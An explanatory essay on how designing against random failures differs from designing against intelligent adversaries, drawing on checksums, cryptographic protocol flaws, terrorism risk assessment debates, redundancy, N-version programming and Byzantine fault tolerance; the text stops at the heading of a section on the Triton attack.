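# Designing against random failures and designing against intelligent adversaries

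## Two assumptions about what goes wrong

Safety engineering is the practice of designing systems so that accidents are rare and do little damage when they happen. It has separate branches for areas such as aircraft, ships, railway signals and medical devices. Security engineering is the practice of designing systems that keep working while somebody tries to make them fail. It covers systems such as bank payments, military networks and door locks. The two fields overlap a good deal, and a modern car or insulin pump needs both, but they start from different assumptions about what causes failures.

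Safety engineers mostly plan for random failures, which occur by chance at a rate that does not depend on the defender's plans. For example, a valve may stick, or a stray particle may flip a bit in a memory chip. Fitting a spare valve does not make the old one stick more often, so engineers can look up how often valves stick and decide how many spares are worth buying. Security engineers plan for an adversary, an opponent who observes the defence, chooses where and when to act, and changes method when blocked. If a householder puts a better lock on the front door, a burglar may try the window instead, so the old figures for window break-ins are no longer reliable.

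The difference matters in practice to anyone who has a playbook, an emergency procedure written in advance. A playbook has a trigger (the signal or threshold that starts it), a fixed list of steps, and a state to reach at the end. In an ordinary fire drill, for example, the alarm sounds, everybody takes the stairs, and the building ends up empty with its doors unlocked. That works well against accidental fires, but it may not work against someone who wants the building empty and unlocked.

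The contrast between random failures and intelligent adversaries is a simplification. Safety engineers also plan for failures that cause other failures, for people who press the wrong button, and for software faults, which, unlike the failure of a worn valve, are not random because the same inputs trigger the same fault every time. Anderson (2020) describes two cases in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of his security engineering textbook. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, killed three patients and injured three more because an operator who edited the settings too quickly could make it deliver far too much radiation. The Boeing 737 Max had software that adjusted the aircraft's trim based on a single sensor, although bird strikes and ground handlers often damage such sensors. Two crashes killed 346 people. Neither design error would have shown up in component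 failure rates, but safety engineers have methods for finding both kinds.

Still, nobody at the Therac-25's keyboard was searching for the fatal sequence of keystrokes. Anderson uses infusion pumps, which drip drugs into hospital patients, to show how differently people react to the threat of deliberate attacks. The pumps kill thousands of Americans a year, largely because their controls are confusing, yet the US Food and Drug Administration issued no advisories about more than 300 models with such problems. When hackers showed that they could change the dose on several models of one pump over wifi, the agency told hospitals to stop using it, though nobody had died that way. Anderson finds these priorities odd, but suggests that people may intuitively grasp that a one-in-a-million chance of an accident is little comfort if an opponent can arrange the inputs that cause it.

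The two fields are usually divided by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attack, partly because people who work on AI risk often use the two words interchangeably. Intent is a reasonable first test, but I think a designer needs to ask a slightly different question, whether the cause of the trouble responds to the defence, because the engineering changes when it does. A vandal who throws stones at whatever he happens to pass means harm, but he doesn't respond to the defence, so the owner of a bus shelter can treat him much like hail, by counting broken panes per year and buying thicker glass.

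Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in *Security Science (SecSci)*, make the same point in terms of engineers' guarantees, which hold only if a system's surroundings meet certain assumptions. A bridge, for example, will carry its load if the wind stays below some speed. Such guarantees are useful when the surroundings are passive, because the assumptions then stay true for a while. They write that in security the environment "actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions", so a system can fail even when its engineers follow the best practice of the day.

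### The same checksum against noise and against a forger

A checksum illustrates the difference numerically. Noise on a wire can flip some of the bits in a message, so the sender uses a public formula to compute a short check value from the message, here 32 bits long, and sends both. The receiver applies the same formula to the message that arrives and discards it if the result doesn't match the check value received.

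Suppose the noise is so bad that what arrives is effectively random. Only one of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible check values fits the message that arrived, so the damaged message gets through with probability 1/2^32, or roughly 2.3 × 10^-10. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the general rule that a check of k bits misses completely random corruption with probability 1/2^k, whichever formula the designer picks.

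Real noise usually flips only a few bits, and a good formula does far better in that case. The cyclic redundancy code, a common kind of checksum, detects every error that involves fewer than a certain number of bits. In *Internet Protocol Small Computer System Interface (iSCSI) Cyclic Redundancy Check (CRC)/Checksum Considerations*, Sheinwald, Satran and colleagues (2002) studied error detection for computers that send stored data to each other over a network, where they wanted undetected errors to be "next-to-impossible". Assuming a burst-error rate of 10^-10, with three flipped bits as the most common burst, they calculated that the chance of an undetected burst in an 8-kilobyte block was at most 6.5 × 10^-41.

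An attacker can intercept a payment order for £100, change the amount to £9,000, apply the public checksum formula to the new message and attach the result. The receiver's check will pass every time, so the probability of an undetected change is 1, however long the checksum is. Lin and colleagues use this case to explain why the two fields need different tools.

Both figures are correct for the same checksum. Suppose a 1,000-bit message carries a 32-bit check, making 1,032 bits in total. Of the 2^1032 − 1 ways to alter those bits, 2^1000 − 1 produce a different message with a matching check value. That is about one in 2^32, which explains the small probability. But there are still an enormous number of these undetectable alterations, and Eve can choose whichever one she wants, whereas noise produces one only by chance.

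Cyclic codes even make it easy for Eve to choose changes that the check will miss. Sheinwald and colleagues explain that the check value for the sum of two messages is the sum of their check values, so network equipment can change a packet's header and correct the check without reprocessing the whole packet. Eve can use the same arithmetic to flip chosen bits and correct the check without reading the rest of the message.

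A keyed code, or message authentication code, fixes this. Sender and receiver share a secret number, the key, and compute the check value from the message and the key together. Eve can still change the amount, but she cannot compute the value that goes with it. If the code is sound, she has to guess, and with a 32-bit value each guess has a 1 in 2^32 chance of succeeding. That is the same figure as before, but it gives less protection against Eve because she can keep trying on purpose. At a million guesses a second, against a receiver that allows unlimited attempts, she would get through all 2^32 values in about 72 minutes. Designers therefore use longer codes or limit the number of attempts.

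A keyed code also protects only against attacks its designer anticipated. Eve can steal the key, or she can record a genuine payment order and send it again next week, and the check value will still be valid. To prevent this kind of replay, the sender has to include something in the message that shows when it was sent.

### Murphy's computer and Satan's

*Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995) compares two programming jobs. One is to program Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes that job as writing a program that works "even in the face of random errors and mistakes". The other is to program Satan's computer, a network under an adversary's control whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

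Cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other, illustrate the difference between random failures and deliberate attacks. They can be hard to get right even though they may have only two to five messages. One of Britain's largest banks wanted its cash machines to work overnight while its mainframes were busy, so it stored each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip. A thief with a card-encoding machine found that he could replace the account number on his own card with somebody else's, type his own PIN and take the other person's money. He did not need to break the encryption, because nothing linked the PIN to the account. A scratch would hardly ever have changed a card's account number to another customer's and left the PIN intact.

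A subtler case involved a protocol that Needham himself had published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. In the relevant part, Alice sends Bob a random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back her number and a random number of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then returns Bob's number. Only she could have read it, so Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

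Seventeen years later, a researcher named Lowe found the flaw. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her opening message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on under Alice's name. Only Alice can decrypt Bob's reply, so Charlie forwards it to her. She takes it for Charlie's reply, decrypts it and returns Bob's number to Charlie, who passes it to Bob. Bob now believes that Charlie is Alice. Anderson and Needham compare this to a trick that the mathematician John Conway described for beating a grandmaster at postal chess, which is to play two grandmasters at once, one as white and one as black, and relay their moves to each other. Adding the parties' names to the messages fixed the flaw.

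No component failed in that attack. Every message arrived intact and all the encryption worked, so years of trouble-free running would not have revealed the flaw. Another well-known protocol, by Denning and Sacco, went twelve years before anyone noticed that Bob could use it to impersonate Alice. Twelve years without trouble would be good evidence that a valve is reliable, but they are weak evidence that a protocol is secure, because a flaw like this shows only when someone looks for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard people looked.

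Protocols are an extreme case, though. Anderson and Needham assume an opponent who can read, block and rewrite every message, and they note that whether a flaw permits a real attack depends on the details of the application. Few burglars or saboteurs have that much control. An ordinary emergency procedure will usually face an opponent who can interfere with some parts and only watch others.

### An invented chemical plant

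An imaginary chemical plant keeps a toxic gas under pressure. Three sensors in the main hall measure the concentration of gas in the air, and a controller starts the emergency procedure when at least two of them read high. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. It prevents a single sensor that sticks high or low from triggering the procedure needlessly or hiding a leak.

Once two sensors agree, the controller closes the feed valves, stops the pumps and sounds a siren. The staff walk to a single assembly point beside the main gate, where a supervisor counts them. The plant is then shut down with nobody in the hall. This is its safe state, the condition a system goes into when something is wrong. The staff drill this procedure every quarter and always take the same route.

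Against accidents this is a good procedure. A single assembly point makes the count quick, and a fixed route means that frightened people have little to decide. The drills turn up blocked doors and new staff who do not know the siren. But the procedure makes several assumptions, and its authors in this invented plant probably never wrote them down:

- Leaks happen by chance. The engineers decided how much protection to install from how often seals and pipes fail, and they expect that frequency to stay the same whatever they install.
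- The sensors fail separately. A fault in one makes a fault in another no more likely, and the vote is worth much less without that.
- The signals are honest. A sensor may be worn or badly calibrated, but nobody is holding a can of test gas under two of them. Anyone who did would satisfy the voting rule every time, much as Eve satisfies the checksum.
- Shutting down is harmless. It costs some production, and nobody stands to gain from a stopped plant and an empty hall.
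- Nobody exploits the steps. Anyone who has watched a drill from the road knows that a few minutes after the siren the entire shift will be standing beside the main gate.

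## Estimating likelihood when the opponent can choose

The invented plant's engineers assumed that leaks happen by chance, and they used that assumption to decide how much protection to buy. The usual method for such decisions is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which means assigning probabilities to chains of events and adding up likelihood times consequence. Engineers developed it to study accidents in nuclear reactors. With made-up figures for the invented plant, it goes like this:

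1. The engineers list the events that could start an accident and look up how often each one happens. Suppose a serious leak happens once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year.
2. They draw a branching diagram, called an event tree, of what could happen next. Suppose the sensors detect 99 leaks in 100, and the feed valves then close 98 times in 100.
3. They multiply along each branch. An undetected leak happens 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, and a detected leak with a stuck valve happens 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.00198 times a year.
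4. They estimate the harm at the end of each branch, say ten deaths for an undetected leak, one for a stuck valve and none if everything works.
5. They multiply each frequency by its harm and add up: 0.001 × 10 + 0.00198 × 1 = 0.01198 deaths a year, or about one death every 83 years.

The total is mostly useful for comparing improvements. Halving the share of leaks that the sensors miss would prevent about 0.005 deaths a year, while keeping the valves from ever sticking would prevent about 0.002, so at equal cost the engineers should improve the sensors. This advice is sound if the failure rates stay the same after the engineers act on them, and for seals and valves they do.

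After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government merged 22 agencies into a new Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the national laboratories that advised it proposed PRA for terrorism too. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise the formula that the department came to use:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

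Threat is the probability that an attack occurs, vulnerability is the probability that an attempted attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Suppose the invented plant's analysts put the chance of attempted sabotage at 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of success at one half and the deaths at 20. The risk is then 0.01 deaths a year, nearly the same as for leaks, so the two problems seem to deserve about the same money. But the leak figure comes from a long record of past failures, while the sabotage figure is a guess about what someone will decide after looking at the plant.

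### Estimates that an attacker can use

Suppose a government's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who knows the ranking. He avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail, so he chooses the third. The attacks that the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening, because the attacker used the ranking to make his choice.

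An attacker who has no idea which attack would work may trust the defender's experts and try the one they think most likely to succeed. Their estimate of the most likely attack then comes true, and this would happen even if the ranking came from a random number generator. The same estimates can therefore go with different real risks, depending on how the attacker uses them.

Estimates of vulnerability have a similar problem, because the attacker picks the day. A saboteur at the invented plant might have a 10% chance of success on most days and a 90% chance on the ten days a year when both supervisors are away. His average chance over the year is about 12%, but a patient saboteur will wait for one of the ten days. As Brown and Cox point out, an estimate of "the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs" means little until the analyst says how long the attacker is willing to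 wait.

Attackers rarely see the defender's estimates, and governments classify them. That is a fair objection to the example of the five ranked attacks, but it doesn't apply to the patient saboteur, who only needs to watch the car park, or to Brown and Cox's main example, where the attacker never sees the defender's analysis.

### Two possible attacks and one budget

An attacker can carry out only one of two plans, A or B. Both sides know that A would succeed with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an unprotected target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, cutting deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, so he picks B.

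According to a simple PRA, the attacker will choose B and the defender should spend everything on B. But suppose the attacker can investigate B beforehand and learn for certain whether it will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and he attacks B. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and he tries A, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The chance that he tries A and succeeds is therefore 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

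Defending only B saves 900,000 lives when the attacker uses B and none when he uses A, so it saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Splitting the defence saves 800,000 lives in any successful attack, so it saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.12 × 800,000 = 576,000 on average. Splitting therefore saves 36,000 more lives on average, even though the defender's original probabilities were correct. The defender's mistake was to predict the attacker's choice from what the defender knew, when the attacker would know more by the time he chose.

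If nothing the attacker can learn would change his target, defending only B is right. Suppose research could move B's chance of success only to 0.8 or 0.4, and A's only to 0.35 or 0.25. B then looks better whatever he finds, so he always attacks B. Defending only B still saves 540,000 lives, while splitting saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000.

Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can test both plans and uses A if both would work. He attacks A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise gives up. The following table shows the expected deaths in each case, based on their figures.

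| Defence | Attacker learns nothing decisive | Attacker can test B | Attacker can test both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |
| A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |

Often the defender doesn't know which column applies. Everything the defender knows is consistent with the chance of an attack on A being 0, 0.3 or 0.4. Brown and Cox call such a range of values an uncertainty set.

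They also write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans, because only then does he sometimes give up. That is true of the number of attacks, but not of deaths. An attacker who has tested both plans launches only plans that work, so with no defence he succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% for an attacker who has to guess.

The example favours PRA in one respect, because the attacker ignores the defence. If he wanted to kill as many people as possible and saw that B was heavily protected, he would expect 60,000 deaths from B and 300,000 from A. He would switch to A without doing any research, and the split defence, with at most 120,000 expected deaths, would be much better.

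Records of past attacks can mislead too. In another invented case from Brown and Cox, attacks of type A succeeded 505 times out of 1,100 (46%) and attacks of type B succeeded 110 times out of 1,011 (11%). It seems obvious that the defender should strengthen defences against A. But the attackers know that some of their teams are much better than others:

| Team | Type A successes | Type B successes |
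|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Both teams succeed about twice as often with B as with A. A has the better overall record only because the elite teams mostly used it. If the defender strengthens A and the attackers move to B, each team's success rate will roughly double.

### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

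This argument grew out of an assessment that DHS completed in 2006. It ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Dozens of experts estimated the probabilities of steps such as choosing a target, choosing a pathogen and acquiring it, and an 18-stage event tree combined their estimates. The department asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work.

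In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its 2008 National Academies report, the council's committee objected that the assessment treated terrorists' deliberate decisions as random events, with probabilities that ignored how much damage each choice would do. It recommended that nobody use the assessment to make decisions until the department had fixed these and other faults. Some of the others had nothing to do with adversaries, such as models of disease spread that the committee thought were more complicated than the data could support.

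Five committee members, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), argue in the journal article *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the method would have made the 2001 attacks look insignificant. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as the weapon, and multiplying them would have produced a tiny number. But that number doesn't show that the method would have underrated the overall threat, because dividing a threat into many detailed scenarios makes each one improbable without changing their total probability. The article's stronger point is that terrorists choose among the scenarios, so the analysis should calculate the probability of each choice instead of taking it as an input.

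DHS disputed much of this. Responding to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) argued that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists want and how they decide. It also noted that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete", and that risk experts disagreed about whether PRA suits terrorism. It objected most strongly to the proposed replacements, which it said assumed that terrorists would know which choices do the most damage, when the US government, after years of building models, still could not always predict that itself. DHS argued that the models should use the damage terrorists expect, about which it had little information.

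Ezell and von Winterfeldt had written a supporting note for the department's response. In 2010, they and three co-authors published a fuller defence of PRA, which Brown and Cox's article attacks. Ezell and colleagues called expected losses "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They saw no fundamental difference between judging probabilities for terrorism and judging them for natural hazards or machines, because in every case the analyst relies on the knowledge available at the time. This argument has some merit, since people often form sensible expectations about other people's choices, and a bookmaker can put odds on an election as well as on the weather.

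Ezell also wrote a letter in reply to Brown and Cox, and they answered it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, deal with three of his points:

- Ezell said that analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot take account of things that terrorists know and they don't.
- Ezell said that toy examples do not show that the alternative methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.
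- Ezell objected to their remark that experts predict political and military events slightly worse than random guessing, and cited a military forecasting project that aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of that project. Simple models could come close to the target largely by assuming that current conflicts would continue, but such models miss the start and end of every conflict.

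I think Brown and Cox are right that terrorism differs in principle from machine failure. But their examples can't show how often PRA leads to bad decisions in practice, and large terrorist attacks are too rare to provide much evidence. Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Brown had sat on the committee and co-written one of the models it recommended, and the department complained that Parnell, the chairman, had been promoting another at conferences.

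A second, broader review, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), was also critical. It found that none of the department's methods, except those for natural disasters, was yet adequate for decisions, because nobody had tested their validity. The review still kept the three terms of the formula. Its last chapter, *The Path Forward*, advised the department to treat risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, while recognising how complex each term is for terrorism. This advice does not require multiplying the three terms, so it allows for them to affect one another.

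### Models in which the attacker decides

The alternatives that the 2008 committee recommended keep PRA's probabilities for chance events, such as whether an attempt to release a pathogen fails. But when the tree reaches a decision by the attacker, the model selects the option that is best for the attacker. In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) distinguish methods that represent terrorists' decisions as the defender's uncertainties from methods that represent them as decisions. They compare several methods of each kind on the same problem, screening shipping containers for radioactive material.

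In a defender-attacker-defender model, the defender first invests in protection that is too large to hide. The attacker sees it and chooses the most damaging attack still possible. The defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment has made available, such as stockpiled vaccine.

Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, work through a small example with three possible attacks, each of which does 10 units of damage against no defence. The defender has a budget of 3, which is enough for one of two programmes:

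| Programme | Cost | Damage from attack 1 | Damage from attack 2 | Damage from attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Second | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose experts gave attack 2 an 80% chance and the others 10% each (these probabilities are added to the example). The expected damage would be 5.7 under the first programme and 7.7 under the second, so a PRA would recommend the first. But an attacker who saw the purchase would use attack 1, which would still do 9 units of damage after the emergency response. Brown and colleagues' model recommends the second programme because its emergency response can be divided so that no attack does more than 6.5 units.

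Under this rule, called minimax, the defender finds the worst loss that the attacker could cause against each defence, then chooses the defence for which that loss is smallest. The defender can also apply it to an uncertainty set. In the table of expected deaths above, the worst figure is 342,000 for defending B heavily, 144,000 for defending both lightly and 612,000 for defending A heavily. The minimax choice is therefore to defend both lightly, and the defender can make it without knowing which column applies.

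The drawback of this approach is over-caution. If the attacker turns out to know nothing decisive, the split leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending B alone. The three-attack example is also somewhat more pessimistic because the defender has to divide the emergency response without knowing which attack has happened. If the defender knew, the worst damage would be 6 instead of 6.5.

The National Academies' committee accepted that the model was "very conservative" and said that good managers protect against the worst attacks. It added that if terrorists have some aim other than maximum damage, the defender will do better than the model predicts. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the department's objection. A defender who spends the budget on an attack that only a brilliant opponent could carry out may have little left for the crude attack that somebody tries.

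Analysts can reduce this problem by assuming realistic limits on the attacker's money and skills, or by using a smaller uncertainty set. If the set contains only one probability for each event, minimax gives the same answer as minimizing expected loss. Another approach is adversarial risk analysis, which *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis. It drops the usual game-theory assumption that both sides know the basic facts of the contest and know that the other side knows them.

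The engineers at the invented plant can keep their leak figures. For sabotage, they could describe a plausible opponent, such as a former employee who has seen the drills and has a can of test gas, and ask how much harm the procedure would let that person do. They could then compare possible changes by how much each reduces that harm, without the 1-in-1,000 guess.

The engineers would still need some estimate of likelihood to decide how much to spend on preventing sabotage and how much on preventing leaks. Minimax is not much help, because the worst case at a plant full of toxic gas is always terrible. A rough estimate may be enough, provided they check whether their decision would change if the true likelihood were ten times higher or lower.

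### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Expert scoring is still used despite the debate. In early 2025 senior US counterterrorism officials said that the jihadist threat had grown while the resources to counter it had shrunk, so rankings of terrorist groups by risk now matter more.

The US military has used a common framework, the Joint Risk Analysis Methodology, since 2016. To apply it to a terrorist group, one part of the Defense Department surveys its specialists for a threat score, then subtracts a score for the pressure that military operations put on the group. The result is a likelihood from 1 to 4. Analysts multiply this by a consequence score from 1 to 4, where the bombing of the warship USS Cole counts as 1, the attacks of 11 September 2001 count as 3 and an existential threat counts as 4. The product places the risk in one of four bands.

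The calculation accounts for pressure on the group but has no separate step for how the group might respond. Multiplying likelihood by consequence can also give very different threats the same score. An unrestrained group that could manage only an attack like the one on the Cole scores 4 × 1 = 4, as does a well-contained group that might threaten the country's existence. Commanders can still tell the two apart because analysts also plot likelihood and consequence separately on a chart.

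Security agencies have used models that treat attackers as decision-makers for narrower tasks. They have used game theory to plan vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, assign air marshals to flights and schedule Coast Guard patrols, often by randomising where the guards go. The method suits these tasks because the defender makes the same decision repeatedly and the attacker has a fairly short list of targets. Even for these tasks, many of the models assume that the attacker is perfectly rational and well informed, much the same assumption that DHS objected to in 2008.

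## Checking whether backups fail together

The engineers at the invented plant also assumed that their three gas sensors fail independently, which let them multiply the sensors' failure probabilities to get the chance that all three fail. Redundancy, which means installing more parts than the job needs, is useful mostly when failures are independent.

Suppose each sensor misses a leak 1% of the time, independently of the others. The two-out-of-three vote fails when at least two sensors miss the same leak. There are three possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two miss it is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = 0.000297. The chance that all three miss it is 0.01³ = 0.000001, which brings the total to 0.000298, or about 3 in 10,000. One sensor alone would miss 100 leaks in 10,000, so adding two sensors cuts missed leaks by a factor of more than 30.

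Real sensors share more than this calculation allows. One technician may calibrate all three from the same faulty bottle of test gas, or dust from one job may clog them all. This is a common-cause failure, where one cause disables several supposedly separate parts at once. The simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures comes from causes that hit every part together. If the share is a tenth, the calculation changes as follows:

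1. Each sensor fails from causes of its own 0.9% of the time, and a shared cause disables all three 0.1% of the time.
2. The separate failures defeat the vote with probability 3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³, or about 0.00024.
3. The shared cause defeats it with probability 0.001.
4. The total is about 0.00124, or 12 in 10,000.

The vote now fails four times as often, and the shared cause accounts for about 10 of the 12 failures in every 10,000 leaks. Adding more sensors of the same kind hardly helps. Five sensors with a three-out-of-five vote would fail about once in 100,000 leaks if they were independent, but with the shared cause they fail 10 times in 10,000. Keeping three sensors and halving the shared fraction, perhaps by buying them from different makers, reduces failures to about 8 in 10,000.

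Engineers estimate the shared fraction from past failures of similar equipment, so it describes accidents rather than attacks. Suppose all three sensors are the same model and accept the same factory password. An opponent who learns the password can silence all of them and make the vote fail. If the opponent has a 20% chance of learning it, the vote fails in 20% of attacks, and adding more sensors with the same password doesn't lower that rate.

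An intruder can defeat the system even if the sensors have no flaw in common. Suppose each of the three sensors is occasionally out for calibration, and the controller still requires two high readings. While one sensor is out, the intruder has to disable only one of the other two, and he can choose to attack then.

### Programs that different people wrote

Three copies of the same program contain the same bugs, so a vote among them protects only against hardware faults. In 1978 computer scientists proposed N-version programming to address this. Several teams write the program separately from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

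Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same bugs from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

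The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or about 1%. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two inputs.

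Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always after rounding. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled the case where the points form an angle of zero but forgot the case of 180 degrees. Two programs with that error failed on 231 and 37 inputs, and the 37 were all among the 231. The preliminary analysis found that every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same errors.

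Knight and Leveson noted that hardware has the same problem. An aircraft had recently crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Their own result came from a single small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so they concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it fails.

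In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They had 23 models each write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, there were 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle through all three, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

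Twenty-one of the 48 programs failed at least once, which makes 210 possible pairs of failing programs. In 121 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of the 121, the two programs came from different agent systems, such as Claude Code and Gemini. Using a different company's tool or another programming language therefore did not guarantee different mistakes.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. The majority answer was never wrong in 68% of the groups.

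Those averages apply to inputs that arrive at random. An opponent who knows one of the 419 inputs that defeat the worst group can send it every time. Voting among diverse programs is worth using against accidents, and it may leave an opponent with fewer inputs to find, but the average failure count doesn't measure how hard those inputs are to find.

### Random and targeted removal of network nodes

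A backup may also depend on a part that has no backup. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares what happens to a network when its nodes fail at random and when somebody removes the most connected ones first.

"Error and Attack Tolerance of Complex Networks" compares two model networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the even network, links join random pairs of nodes, so most nodes have about four. In the hub network, nodes join one at a time and tend to link to nodes that already have many links, so a few hubs end up with very many. For each network, the paper reports the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes and the share of nodes that must be removed before the network breaks into small pieces. It reports the same measurements for a map of the Internet and a sample of the web.

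| Network | Nodes removed at random | Most connected nodes removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Even model | Paths lengthen steadily; breaks up at about 28% removed | Nearly the same |
| Hub model | Paths unchanged at 5% removed; shrinks slowly without a sudden break-up | Paths twice as long at 5% removed; breaks up at about 18% |
| Internet map, 6,209 nodes | Paths unchanged at 2.5% removed | Paths more than three times as long at 2.5% removed; breaks up at about 3% |
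| Web sample, 325,729 pages | Paths lengthen slightly, then stay the same | Breaks up at about 6.7% removed |

Most nodes in a hub network have only one or two links, so a random failure nearly always hits a node that hardly matters. At the time, about 0.33% of Internet routers were out of order at any moment, far below the 2.5% that the network could lose without harm. The Internet's operators could therefore have learned very little from years of good service about how the network would perform under an attack on its hubs.

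The experiment assumes that the attacker has a complete map and can remove any node on it. Each node in the Internet map represents a whole network, such as an Internet provider's, so removing 2.5% of the nodes means disabling about 155 networks, including the largest. An attack on that scale would be extremely difficult. The results show how much the choice of target matters, but not whether anyone could reach those targets.

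The invented plant has a hub too, because the whole procedure runs through a single controller. A good controller rarely fails, so it contributes little to an estimate based on failure rates. But an intruder who has studied the plant would probably ignore the sensors and attack the controller first.

### Backups that crash and backups that lie

Some backups have no central controller. For example, several computers may each keep a copy of a bank's ledger and have to agree among themselves which payments have gone through. The number of computers needed depends on how the faulty ones behave.

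In a crash fault, a machine stops. Suppose up to f of n machines may crash. Messages can be slow, so the working machines can't tell a crashed machine from one that is late to reply, and they can wait for only n − f replies before they decide. Any two groups of that size must share at least one machine, or one group could approve a payment while the other cancelled it. The groups are certain to overlap only if 2(n − f) is greater than n, so n must be at least 2f + 1. To survive one crash, the bank needs three machines, any two of which can decide.

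A faulty machine may also send false messages, perhaps because an intruder controls it. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault, after a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each control one of three machines, and Charlie is dishonest. His machine and Alice's approve a payment while Bob's is slow to answer. Charlie's machine then sends Bob's a false message that nobody has approved anything, and those two machines cancel the payment. Alice's ledger now shows the payment as approved and Bob's shows it as cancelled, although both of them are honest.

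Any two groups that can make a decision must share at least one honest machine. If up to f of n machines may be lying, two groups of n − f share at least n − 2f machines. That overlap must be at least f + 1 to include an honest one, so n must be at least 3f + 1. Tolerating one lying machine therefore takes four machines. Any three of them can decide, and any two groups of three share at least two machines, at most one of which is lying. Some systems need fewer machines because they use digital signatures and strict limits on message delay.

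The plant doesn't need a fourth sensor to handle one that sends false readings, because all three report to one controller and the two correct readings outvote the false one. This arrangement depends entirely on the controller being trustworthy.

Both formulas assume a value for f, the number of faulty machines the system must tolerate. If machines fail by chance, engineers can calculate how often more than f will be faulty at once. But if four machines run the same software and an intruder finds a flaw in it, all four may send false messages. Tolerating four such machines would take 13 in total, and if the other nine ran the same software, the intruder could take them over too.

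### The Triton attack on safety controllers

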